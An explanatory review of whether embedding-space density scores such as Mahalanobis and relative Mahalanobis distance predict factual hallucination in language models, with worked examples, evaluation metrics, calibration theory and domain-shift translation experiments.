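# Does input novelty in embedding space predict factual hallucination in language models?

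## What density scores measure and how hallucination is counted

Large language models sometimes write fluent statements that are false about the world, which researchers call factual hallucinations. The wording rarely shows that a statement is false, so researchers have looked for warning signs inside the model. One family of signs is based on unfamiliarity. As a model processes a text, it computes vectors of numbers that represent the text, and a density score measures how far those vectors lie from the vectors of a reference set of familiar texts. A high score on a prompt signals input novelty, meaning that the prompt is unlike the reference texts. It is not obvious whether a high score also signals that the model's answer is likely to be false.

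Suppose a user asks a language model, "In which town was Edith Hallam born?" Hallam is a Victorian botanist, invented for this example, who is mentioned on a few web pages. The model answers "Norwich", but she was born in Derby. Another user types "yo, birth-town of the relativity bloke Einstein, gimme", and the model correctly answers "Ulm".

A reference set of trivia questions would contain thousands of sentences built like the question about Hallam and hardly any built like the one about Einstein. A score that responds mainly to a prompt's form would therefore flag the true answer about Einstein and pass the false one about Hallam. A score that responds to how rarely the training data mention a person would do the opposite. A prompt can be unfamiliar in either of these ways, both or neither, and the definition of a density score doesn't determine which kind of unfamiliarity it measures.

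### From a text to a distance

A language model consists of a stack of layers. At each layer it computes, for every token, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers; the literature calls this vector a hidden state, an embedding or a representation. The vector depends on the surrounding tokens as well as on the token itself, so the hidden state of "born" after Hallam's name differs somewhat from that of "born" after Einstein's. To get one vector for a whole text, the usual method is to average. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, use the final layer: if $h_1, \dots, h_L$ are the hidden states of the $L$ tokens of an input, its vector is

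$$z = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} h_i .$$

Averaging token vectors puts texts of any length into the same space, but it also dilutes the effect of individual words. In a ten-token question about a birthplace, a two-token name directly supplies a fifth of the average. The rest comes from words that all birthplace questions share, and the name can affect their vectors only through context.

The reference set determines what counts as "familiar". Ideally it would contain everything the model has read. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* that the training data of large models are either unknown or too vast to search, so researchers use a sample. For a summarizer, Ren and colleagues used 10,000 BBC articles with their summaries, taken from the dataset on which they had fine-tuned it. For a translation model, they used 100,000 English–French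 sentence pairs. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, work with ready-made chat models and use about 1,000 examples of each task. A high score then means that an input is unlike those thousand examples, even though the model may have read millions of texts like it.

The Mahalanobis distance (MD) starts from the mean $\mu$ of the reference vectors and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table of how much the vectors vary in each direction and how those variations go together:

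$$\mathrm{MD}(x) = (x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu).$$

When the coordinates are uncorrelated, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum, over all coordinates, of the squared gap between $x$ and the mean divided by that coordinate's variance. A gap of a given size therefore adds more to the total in coordinates where the reference texts vary less.

Suppose that two-dimensional vectors have mean $(0,0)$ and covariance $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, so their variance is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. In Euclidean distance, the point $(4,0)$ is 4 units from the mean and $(0,3)$ is 3 units away. Their squared MDs are $16/4 = 4$ and $9/1 = 9$, so $(0,3)$ is more unusual by this measure even though it is closer to the mean. It is three standard deviations from the mean along its axis, while $(4,0)$ is two.

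Ren and colleagues use the squared form above, while Agnimo and colleagues take its square root, which would give 2 and 3. For MD, the choice doesn't affect the ranking, because taking the square root preserves the order of positive numbers.

The word "density" comes from the Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. If the reference vectors follow this distribution, squared MD equals minus twice the logarithm of the probability density at $x$, plus a constant. Real vectors may not follow it. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) link the uneven performance of MD on image models to large variations in the length of the feature vectors, which violate the Gaussian assumption. Rescaling every vector to length one improved detection consistently across 44 models. These results are a reason for caution with text embeddings, but they were measured only on image models.

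Small samples also cause problems. The hidden states of Llama-2-7B, one of the models that Agnimo and colleagues test, have 4,096 entries, and 1,000 examples are too few to estimate a covariance matrix of that size. The estimated matrix has no inverse unless researchers add a small constant to its diagonal or reduce the number of entries in the vectors. Two groups that handle this differently can both report "MD" but have computed rather different quantities.

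### Relative and robust versions

Some texts are far from everything. A page full of typing errors will have a large MD to a set of news articles, but it would also have a large MD to most other sets, and the distance says little about whether the text has left the domain of news. The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) tries to discount this generic strangeness by subtracting the distance to a broad background corpus:

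$$\mathrm{RMD}(x) = \mathrm{MD}(x;\mu,\Sigma) - \mathrm{MD}(x;\mu_0,\Sigma_0),$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of the background. Agnimo and colleagues use C4, a large collection of English web text, and so do Ren and colleagues for summarization.

Suppose the background in the example has mean $(0,0)$ and covariance $\mathrm{diag}(9,9)$. The background distances are then $16/9 \approx 1.8$ for $(4,0)$ and $9/9 = 1$ for $(0,3)$. Subtracting them leaves relative scores of about 2.2 and 8, which removes nearly half of the first point's score but only a ninth of the second's. An axis's contribution would cancel completely only if the task and the background had the same mean and variance along it.

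Ren and colleagues interpret a negative RMD as relatively in-domain and a positive one as out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning drawn from a different distribution than the reference texts. Zero is only a rough boundary. The point $(4,0)$ has a positive score, yet its density is about 0.011 under the task's Gaussian and only 0.007 under the background's. This happens because RMD omits a term for how widely each distribution spreads its probability. In this example, the two densities are equal at a score of $\ln(81/4)$, or about 3.0. The omitted term is the same for all texts, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but anyone who sets a threshold has to choose it using data.

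Taking square roots of the distances can change how RMD ranks texts, although it doesn't change the ranking under MD. Suppose one text has squared distances of 100 to the task and 81 to the background, and another has 16 and 1. With squared distances, the RMD scores are $100-81=19$ and $16-1=15$, so the first text ranks as more unusual. With square roots, the scores are $10-9=1$ and $4-1=3$, so the second does. Scores from papers that use different conventions are therefore not directly comparable.

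Robust density estimation (RDE) changes how the reference distribution is fitted. Agnimo and colleagues credit it to work by Yoo and colleagues in 2022 on adversarial examples in text classification, inputs that someone has altered to make a classifier fail. It begins with kernel principal component analysis, which re-describes the vectors by a smaller number of coordinates and can follow curved patterns that a straight projection would miss. The minimum covariance determinant procedure then looks for the subset of reference points that forms the tightest cloud and estimates the mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ from those points. If $\tilde{x}$ is the shortened vector, the score has the familiar form:

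$$\mathrm{RDE}(x) = \sqrt{(\tilde{x}-\hat{\mu})^{\top}\,\hat{\Sigma}^{-1}\,(\tilde{x}-\hat{\mu})}.$$

A one-dimensional example shows what the robust fit does. Suppose the reference values are −1, 0, 1 and an outlier, 10. All four together have mean 2.5 and variance 19.25, so a new value of 5 gets a squared MD of only 0.3. The robust fit uses only the three values closest together, which have mean 0 and variance 2/3, and the squared MD of 5 rises to 37.5. This keeps one odd text in the reference set from making other odd texts look typical.

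### Where the scores came from, and why they are cheap

Density scores began with classifiers, programs that sort an input into one of a fixed number of classes. Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit a Gaussian to each class, with separate means and a shared covariance, and measure the Mahalanobis distance from a new input to the nearest class. They do this at several layers and combine the scores using logistic regression. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains that the classes share a covariance partly because single classes usually have too few examples to estimate a separate matrix for each. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a test of the Gaussian assumption in which assigning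 each image to its nearest class by Mahalanobis distance worked about as well as the classifier's own output, or better.

*Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) applies the same formula to text classifiers, with sentence embeddings in place of image features. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found that MD often fails on unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones, and proposed RMD as a remedy that needs no retraining. A text generator has no classes, so when Ren and colleagues applied the method to summarization and translation, they fitted one Gaussian to all inputs and another to all outputs.

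The classifier work aimed to detect inputs that belong to none of the known classes, not to assess truth. Later work used the same distance to detect false sentences, and that use needs its own evidence.

Density scores are appealing partly because they take little computation. A model already computes its hidden states when it produces an answer, so a density score adds only an average and a little matrix arithmetic to a single pass through the model. *LM-Polygraph* (Fadeeva, Vashurin and colleagues, 2023), a software library of uncertainty methods, rates density scores low in both computation and memory. Many rival methods ask the model the same question repeatedly and measure how much the answers disagree; Agnimo and colleagues draw ten extra answers per question. Density scores do require a reference set and access to the hidden states, and companies that offer their models only through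 a web interface do not usually give that access.

### A new domain, a false statement, an unsupported statement

Three different events can stand behind the phrase "the score detects failures", and the labels for them come from different places.

When the task is to detect text from a new domain, each text's label is the dataset it came from, so nobody needs to read the model's output to assign it. Ren and colleagues score BBC articles alongside articles from other publishers and chat transcripts, and count a success when the non-BBC texts score higher. Density scores were designed for this task and are good at it.

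To identify a false statement, someone has to compare the output with the facts. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, divide factual errors into contradictions, such as the wrong birthplace for a real botanist, and fabrications, such as a botanist who never existed. They also explain why people expect novel inputs to lead to false statements. A model that lacks knowledge has epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data could reduce. One source of it is a mismatch between training texts and new texts, and a model that must answer without the knowledge is more likely to make something up. This argument applies to density scores only if distance from the reference set indicates missing knowledge, which it may not do for the question about Hallam.

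A statement is unsupported if the document given to the model does not back it up, whether or not the statement is true. Researchers call such output unfaithful. Suppose an article misprints the opening year of the Sydney Harbour Bridge as 1931 (the correct year is 1932). A summary that repeats 1931 is faithful even though the date is wrong, and a summary that gives 1932 is unfaithful. A detector can therefore be right about whether a sentence is faithful and wrong about whether it is true, or the reverse.

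Terms for hallucination are also used inconsistently. Agnimo and colleagues call a hallucination "intrinsic" if the supplied context does not support it, and "extrinsic" if it conflicts with what the model should have learned in training, using Wikipedia as a proxy for that knowledge. In older work, "extrinsic" meant that the source document could not confirm a statement, so the word has been used for both kinds of error. An answer that contradicts Wikipedia is usually also false, which makes tests against Wikipedia reasonable but imperfect evidence about factual hallucination.

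The rule for labeling an output matters as much as the definition of hallucination. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries written from supplied documents, Agnimo and colleagues count a response as hallucinated if human annotators marked any passage in it. A long summary with one unsupported clause therefore gets the same label as one that is entirely invented.

Their rule for long encyclopedic answers uses another language model to split each answer into single claims and check them against Wikipedia. Precision is the share of claims that the passages support, recall is the number of supported claims divided by 32 (capped at 1), and the quality of the answer is the harmonic mean of the two. An answer with quality below 0.5 counts as an error. An answer with eight claims, all true and supported, has precision 1, recall $8/32 = 0.25$ and quality 0.4, so it counts as an error even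 though it contains nothing false. An answer with 40 claims, of which 20 are supported, has precision 0.5, recall 0.625 and quality 0.56, so it passes despite its 20 unsupported claims. Testing a score against these labels therefore partly measures how well it predicts short answers.

### Scoring the prompt and scoring the answer

The formula can use a vector from either the prompt or the generated answer. Kang and colleagues make a corresponding distinction for uncertainty measures in general, between those that apply to a question alone and those that apply to a question together with a particular answer.

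A prompt score can be computed before the model writes anything, which is useful for a service designed to decline a question rather than answer it badly. But if a model answers the question about Hallam twice, once with "Norwich" and once with "Derby", both answers have the same score because it depends only on the prompt, so no threshold can keep the true answer and drop the false one. A prompt score can at most identify questions on which errors are frequent.

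An answer score can differ between the two replies, but the difference may not help detect hallucination, because both replies name an English town in the expected form. In the usual chat model, the hidden states of the answer's tokens also depend on the prompt, so an unusual prompt can raise the answer's score even when the answer is plain and correct.

Ren and colleagues compute both input and output scores but fit the backgrounds differently. Their output RMD compares a new output with a task Gaussian, fitted to summaries or translations that people wrote, and a background Gaussian, fitted to text that the model generated on broad data. They use generated text for the background partly because nobody then has to write reference outputs for that corpus. The model's text on unfamiliar material also tends to have visible defects, which sharpens the contrast. Agnimo and colleagues also score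 answers, averaging hidden states over the generated tokens. A result for one of these versions may not hold for another, even where both papers call the score RMD.

### Grading a score

The experiments repeatedly use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose a model gives two wrong answers, with scores of 9 and 4, and two right answers, with scores of 5 and 2. The wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four pairs of a wrong and a right answer (9 against 5, 9 against 2, and 4 against 2), so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 1 means that every wrong answer scores higher than every right one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

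An AUROC below 0.5 means that right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Reversing the order of the four scores, for example, lowers the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.25. The score is still informative, because someone who knew about the reversal could flip it and recover 0.75. But someone who trusted it as a warning would do worse than chance, tending to discard right answers and keep wrong ones. In the experiments of Agnimo and colleagues, the average AUROC of MD is below 0.5 on three of their four datasets. Only a user with labelled answers from the same kind of task can tell whether to flip the score.

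The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) measures how well a score works for selective generation, which means withholding the outputs with the highest scores and showing the rest. For the same four answers, the share of correct answers among those that remain changes as follows.

| Answers withheld | By the score | By a perfect ranking | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
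| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.667 | 0.792 | 0.500 |

PRR divides the gain over random withholding by the largest gain possible:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{0.667-0.500}{0.792-0.500} \approx 0.57 .$$

A perfect score would reach 1 and a useless one about 0. The upside-down score gets −0.57, so using it to decide which answers to withhold lowers the quality of what users see. Published values are calculated the same way, but from thousands of answers and a finer grid of withholding rates.

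Both measures depend on how the experimenter defines a good output. An AUROC of 0.95 for spotting texts from another publisher means something very different from the same score for spotting false answers. PRR also accepts graded quality, which *LM-Polygraph* measures by overlap in words or meaning with a reference text. Word overlap can be high for a short false answer and low for a correct answer worded differently from the reference.

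AUROC also doesn't depend on how common errors are. Agnimo and colleagues evaluated 1,767 answers from Llama-2-7B on a set of short factual questions and counted 1,637 errors. A detector with an AUROC of 1 would perfectly separate the errors from the correct answers, but removing the errors would leave the user with only 130 answers.

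## Theory of when unfamiliar inputs should lead to errors

A density score can predict false answers only if a model makes more mistakes on unfamiliar text than on familiar text. It is reasonable to expect this, but the argument for it depends on assumptions that factual questions often violate. A separate line of theory also predicts many errors on entirely familiar questions.

### Why distance might limit what a model has learned

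Suppose a program estimates house prices from floor area, and its makers fitted it to houses of 50 to 150 square meters. Those data place no direct constraint on its estimate for a house of 250 square meters. If prices and estimates both change gradually with area, though, there is a limit to how wrong the program can be. Let $d$ be the distance from a new input $x$ to the nearest reference point, and let $\varepsilon$ be the program's error at that point. If the true answer changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance and the program's answer by at most $L$, then

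$$\text{error}(x) \le \varepsilon + (K+L)\,d .$$

Suppose the price estimate for a house of 150 square meters is off by \$5,000. If the true price changes by at most \$4,000 per square meter and the estimate changes by at most \$3,000 per square meter, the error for a house of 160 square meters is at most \$75,000. For a house of 250 square meters, the error is at most \$705,000.

The main argument for density scores is that the further an input lies from the reference data, the larger the error a model could make. But the inequality sets only an upper bound on the error. If prices keep following the same trend, the estimate for the largest house could still be very accurate.

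Applying this reasoning to a language model requires several assumptions, the most important being that the embedding preserves the differences that matter for the answer. If we replace the name in "In which town was Edith Hallam born?" with that of another obscure botanist, the averaged vector may hardly move, but the correct answer changes from Derby to Truro. $K$ is then enormous, and the bound permits any error even at a tiny distance. The reasoning works better for a task such as judging whether a film review is favorable, where similar texts usually have the same answer.

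The model must also be accurate near the reference texts, or familiarity does little to guarantee a correct answer. Llama-2-7B would fail this condition on the short factual questions of Agnimo and colleagues, because it got most of them wrong. The bound also uses the distance to the nearest reference text, while the Mahalanobis distance is measured from their mean. If a reference set consists of recipes and tax forms, its mean lies between the two groups, so a text that resembles neither could land near the mean and get a low score.

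Huang and colleagues use "distance awareness" to mean taking into account how similar a new input is to the training data. For a large language model, researchers have to measure that similarity against a sample of the training data. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* that a small sample of such diverse data can easily be biased.

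They nevertheless see a close analogy between the two problems. An image classifier whose only classes are cat and dog must label an airplane as one or the other, and they compare this forced mistake to a hallucination. They treat the prediction of each token as a classification over the vocabulary, and adapt two scores from work on classifiers. One measures how far a hidden state would have to move before a different token became the most likely. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, this score reached an AUROC of 0.69 with a small Llama model, compared with 0.63 for perplexity.

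That score requires no set of familiar texts, so it is not a density score. The other score is closer to a density score because it requires the mean of the training features. When Liu and colleagues estimated this mean from the dataset's own training questions, the AUROC was 0.628, slightly below that of perplexity. When they used a point calculated from the model's weights, the AUROC rose to 0.661. This is a single comparison on one model, but it doesn't support the idea that the useful signal comes from the reference data.

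The analogy is also limited because the classifier has no correct option for the airplane and is certain to be wrong, while a language model can always write the right answer. Strange wording in a question about where Einstein was born makes an error possible but not unavoidable, because the model can still write "Ulm".

### What the score leaves out

A density score depends on the prompt and on the vectors the model computes from it. Whether the answer is false also depends on what the model has learned about the subject and on what is true, either of which can change while the prompt stays the same.

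Suppose a model correctly names the mayor of a town, and the town then elects someone else. The next day, the same question produces the same hidden states, the same density score and the same answer, which is now false.

Changing the model can have a similar effect. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten independent trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one. Kalai and colleagues think the question's unfamiliarity could have contributed to V3's errors, but they take R1's success as a sign that V3's weakness as a model mattered more.

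The model computes the hidden states, so missing knowledge could still leave a trace in them. But the Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions in which the reference texts vary less, whether or not they relate to truth. The trace would strongly affect the score only if it happened to lie in one of those directions.

Whether a model makes an error should depend on whether the prompt's wording is familiar and whether the fact it asks for is common in the training data, which gives four cases.

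| Prompt | Wording | Fact | Expected density score | Expected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In which town was Albert Einstein born?" | Familiar | Frequent | Low | Low |
| "In which town was Edith Hallam born?" | Familiar | Rare | Low | High |
| "yo, birth-town of the relativity bloke Einstein, gimme" | Unusual | Frequent | High | Low, unless the model misreads the request |
| "yo, birth-town of that plant lady Edith Hallam, gimme" | Unusual | Rare | High | High |

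The score and the error rate agree in the first and last rows and disagree in the other two.

The high error rates follow from the way models learn. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that a fact changes a model's weights, in expectation, in proportion to how often it occurs in the training text. Later training on more common material often overwrites the small changes from a rare fact. The training objective also rewards likely continuations, so a model can do fairly well on average by giving a common answer of the right type, such as "Norwich" for a Victorian botanist from England.

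The low density score in the second row is less certain, because rarity can affect the prompt's vector too. Badhe and colleagues note that tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, split rare names into more pieces. If "Edith Hallam" becomes four tokens instead of two, a ten-token question grows to twelve tokens, and the name directly contributes a third of the average instead of a fifth. That could raise the score somewhat, but experiments would have to show whether the increase is large enough to be useful.

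How well a score of wording predicts errors also depends on the mix of the four kinds of prompt. Suppose a model gets 5% of frequent facts and 60% of rare facts wrong, regardless of wording. If rare facts make up 20% of both the familiar and the unusual prompts, the error rate is 16% in both groups, and the score can't predict errors. If they make up 10% of the familiar prompts and 80% of the unusual ones, the error rates are 10.5% and 49%. The score would then seem to detect errors well, although wording has no effect on them. It would fail if people began asking about rare facts in ordinary language.

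### Why familiar questions should produce errors

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, show that a well-trained model should produce falsehoods even when nothing about its input is unusual. They deliberately chose assumptions that favor the model. Every training document is true and contains at most one fact, documents are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and the model writes without a prompt. The facts are "arbitrary", meaning that they cannot be inferred from other facts by any rule. What a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday is an arbitrary fact, whereas $572 < 120523$ is a systematic one.

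The first step in the argument is to estimate how much the training data leave out. If many facts appear only once in the data, many others probably don't appear at all. Suppose ten training statements express fact A four times, fact B three times, and facts C, D and E once each. An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, here 3 out of 10, to estimate the probability that the next statement will express a fact not yet seen.

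The next step uses calibration, which requires a model's probabilities to match the frequencies of what it predicts. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. In the example, a calibrated model must assign at least about 30% of its probability to statements absent from its training data. It has no way to distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

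Kalai and Vempala call the share of one-off facts the monofact estimate, $\widehat{MF}$. In their simplest result, the following holds with a probability of at least 99% for $n$ training documents:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

The third term is negligible if falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, and the last is negligible for a large corpus. The result also requires regularity, meaning that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. Predictable habits violate this condition because a model can learn, for example, that someone eats the same lunch every day.

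Kalai and colleagues extend the result to questions and to the answer "I don't know". The questions a model faces in use come from the same distribution as those in its training data, so there is still no distribution shift. They define the singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$ as the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples $N$. With a probability of at least 99%,

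$$\text{error rate} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \text{miscalibration} ,$$

where $m$ is the number of possible wrong answers to the question that has the fewest.

The main example is birthdays. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers, which makes the second term about 0.005. With 100 million training examples, the third term is about 0.015. If the singleton rate is 20%, a perfectly calibrated model must get at least about 18% of birthday questions wrong.

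The bound uses the birthdays that appeared once in the training data to estimate how many birthdays the data left out. A model could memorize every birthday that appeared once and still satisfy the bound, because its errors could all fall on the missing birthdays. Real models also learn rare facts imperfectly, which adds further errors.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. Large models rarely make such mistakes about Einstein, whose birthday appears in many documents. The two questions differ only in the name, so a novelty score based on their shared form would be the same for both.

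Novelty could still be linked to error. Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift as a separate cause of hallucination and suggest that some models may err when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because the question is unlikely to occur in training data. Kalai and Vempala mention prompts that have no factual completion because their premise is invented, such as a request to name the fifteen elves of San Salami. A density score might detect some of these prompts, but it has much less signal when a model errs because someone's birthday is missing from the training data.

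### Objections to the bound

A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, so hallucination is not inevitable for every system. Kalai and colleagues' bound implies only that such a program is badly calibrated. They claim hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. Later training can reduce hallucination but makes calibration worse. They argue that it often fails to reduce hallucination because most benchmarks give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. On such a test, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right improves the expected score.

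*Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) defines innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements absent from its training data. It shows that, under the sparsity and regular-facts assumptions of Kalai and Vempala, any model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. One version of Kalai and Vempala's original bound weakens as the training corpus grows, but the new bound does not, so a larger corpus alone cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that innovates.

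Innovation is a property of exact statements. Density scores measure a different kind of novelty, so the result does not directly support them. "Edith Hallam was born in Norwich" is an innovation if no training document states it, yet its embedding may lie among those of thousands of true sentences about birthplaces. If the training data contains "Edith Hallam was born in Derby", a search could distinguish the two statements, but distance from the average sentence about a birthplace probably could not.

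Das and Srivastava explain that the framework also counts a statement as a fact only if the source of the training data could have produced it, and treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be facts. This excludes cases in which a model reasons its way to something new and correct. The conclusion is therefore strongest for birthdays and weakest for subjects with rules a model can learn.

Experiments give the theory qualified support. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns as evidence that the novelty of facts in the training set drives hallucination as the theory predicts. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns themselves caution against treating the bound as an equation. The strength of the relation varied considerably with the type and size of the model and with the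 data. They also reduced hallucination by making a model less calibrated, so that it concentrated its probability on facts it had learned well.

The theory does not cover some hallucinations. For example, models invent titles of scientific articles, although most real titles appear in several places online. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason why models must make such errors and suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause. They also see no clear statistical reason why a model must add unsupported claims to a summary or translation, because a system could check each claim against the source document and remove those that fail.

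### The "wrong question" argument

An input's distance from the training data in embedding space may not even show that the input is novel. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that a score based on a classifier's features shows whether an input produces unusual features, while users of the score want to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. An input from the same distribution can produce unusual features, and an input from a different distribution can produce ordinary ones.

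New and familiar inputs may have indistinguishable features. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and their features overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

Useful features may also be present but buried among irrelevant ones. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, Li and colleagues used examples of the unfamiliar images to choose the most informative directions. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one unfamiliar dataset worked worse on others, and nobody knows in advance which kind of novelty will occur. The relative Mahalanobis distance did not solve the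 problem and brought little or no improvement on the more capable models.

A better estimate of density doesn't necessarily help either. In one of their examples, familiar points follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar points follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the familiar points assigns the same density to −2 and 2, although unfamiliar points are much more common near 2 than near −2. Ranking points by distance from 0 gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Ranking them from left to right gives 0.92, but choosing that ranking requires knowing that the unfamiliar points lie to the right.

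Parts of this argument are weaker for text generation. Training a model to classify three kinds of image does little to make it learn features beyond those that separate them, whereas a language model must learn many more distinctions to predict all sorts of text. Density scores do often separate one domain of text from another. Li and colleagues report only one language experiment, in which they trained the language model BART to classify how two sentences relate and tested it on two unfamiliar datasets. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar examples, uncertainty scores also accepted more than 95% of one unfamiliar dataset and more than 92% of the other. This doesn't settle whether the argument holds for text generation, because the scores used the model's output probabilities rather than distance, and the model was choosing labels rather than writing answers.

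The problem of irrelevant features carries over more directly. The hidden states of a prompt reflect its topic, grammar and style as well as the person it names, and a density score has no information about which of these affect the truth of the answer. Text generation also adds a further step, from "this prompt comes from a different distribution" to "this answer is false". By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{error}\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid \text{error})\;p(\text{error})}{p(x)} .$$

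A density score estimates something like $p(x)$, the denominator in Bayes' rule. A low value makes an error more probable only if $p(x \mid \text{error})$, the density of such prompts among those the model gets wrong, falls proportionally less. For example, if slang is as rare among the prompts that lead to errors as it is among all prompts, a prompt containing slang is no more likely than average to lead to an error.

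A density score may be useful even if it doesn't measure exactly the right thing. Li and colleagues accept that such methods sometimes perform reasonably on benchmarks. Under their argument, distance isn't guaranteed to track novelty, and the same reasoning applies to errors, but distance may still correlate with both. How useful the score could be depends on how much more often the model errs on novel prompts.

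### What a perfect novelty detector could achieve

Suppose a detector gives every novel prompt a score of 1 and every familiar prompt a score of 0. A service receives 1,000 prompts, 100 of them novel. The table compares a model that does almost equally badly on both kinds of prompt with one that does much worse on the novel ones.

| | Small gap in error rates | Large gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|
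| Errors on 900 familiar prompts | 360 (40%) | 90 (10%) |
| Errors on 100 novel prompts | 45 (45%) | 60 (60%) |
| Share of all errors flagged | 45 of 405 (11%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
| Share of correct answers flagged | 55 of 595 (9%) | 40 of 850 (5%) |
| AUROC for errors | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Error rate before and after withholding novel prompts | 40.5% → 40% | 15% → 10% |

When a score has only two values, many pairs of a wrong and a right answer are tied, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is then one half plus half the difference between the share of errors flagged and the share of correct answers flagged. In the first case, this gives $0.5 + (0.111-0.092)/2 \approx 0.51$, so the detector is barely better than chance at predicting false answers, even though it perfectly separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

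If $\pi$ is the share of novel prompts, $e_1$ and $e_0$ are the error rates on novel and familiar prompts, and $\bar e$ is the overall error rate, the general formula is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac12 + \frac{\pi(1-\pi)(e_1-e_0)}{2\,\bar e\,(1-\bar e)} .$$

For a given share of novel prompts and a given overall error rate, the gap $e_1-e_0$ determines the highest AUROC that better novelty detection can achieve. If the model errs less often on novel prompts than on familiar ones, the gap is negative and the AUROC falls below 0.5. With 100 novel and 900 familiar prompts, even if every answer to a novel prompt were wrong and the error rate on familiar prompts stayed at 10%, the AUROC would reach only 0.76, because 90 of the 190 errors would still come from familiar prompts.

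Real detectors make mistakes, which lower the figure further. Suppose a graded score separates novel from familiar prompts with an AUROC of 0.95 but carries no other information about errors. Its AUROC for errors would be about 0.66 with the large gap and would remain at about 0.51 with the small one.

A graded score can exceed these ceilings if it also ranks prompts correctly within the novel and familiar groups, for example by giving higher scores to familiar questions about obscure people. It would then contain information about errors that the split between the groups does not capture.

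## Experiments that move a model to a new domain

The strongest evidence for density scores comes from experiments that deliberately make a model's error rate much higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Researchers train a model on one kind of text, such as medical documents or BBC news, and then test it on another, such as film subtitles or chat transcripts. The experiments date from 2019 to 2023, and most of the models were built for a single task. Text from outside the training domain often ruined the output, and density scores were usually good at detecting such text. It is much less clear whether they can separate good outputs from bad ones within a domain.

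### Translations unrelated to their source

In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) trained a German–English translation model on 1.1 million sentence pairs of medical text, then tested it on software texts, laws, the Koran and film subtitles. Given the German for "But be subtle about it", the model produced "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment".

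The paper's main author judged 100 sentence pairs from each domain without knowing which system had produced them. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but its content did not match the source. The hallucination rate was 2% on medical text and averaged 35% on the other four domains. Human translations, mixed in as a control, were also marked as hallucinations 2% of the time, so the medical figure may not include any real hallucinations.

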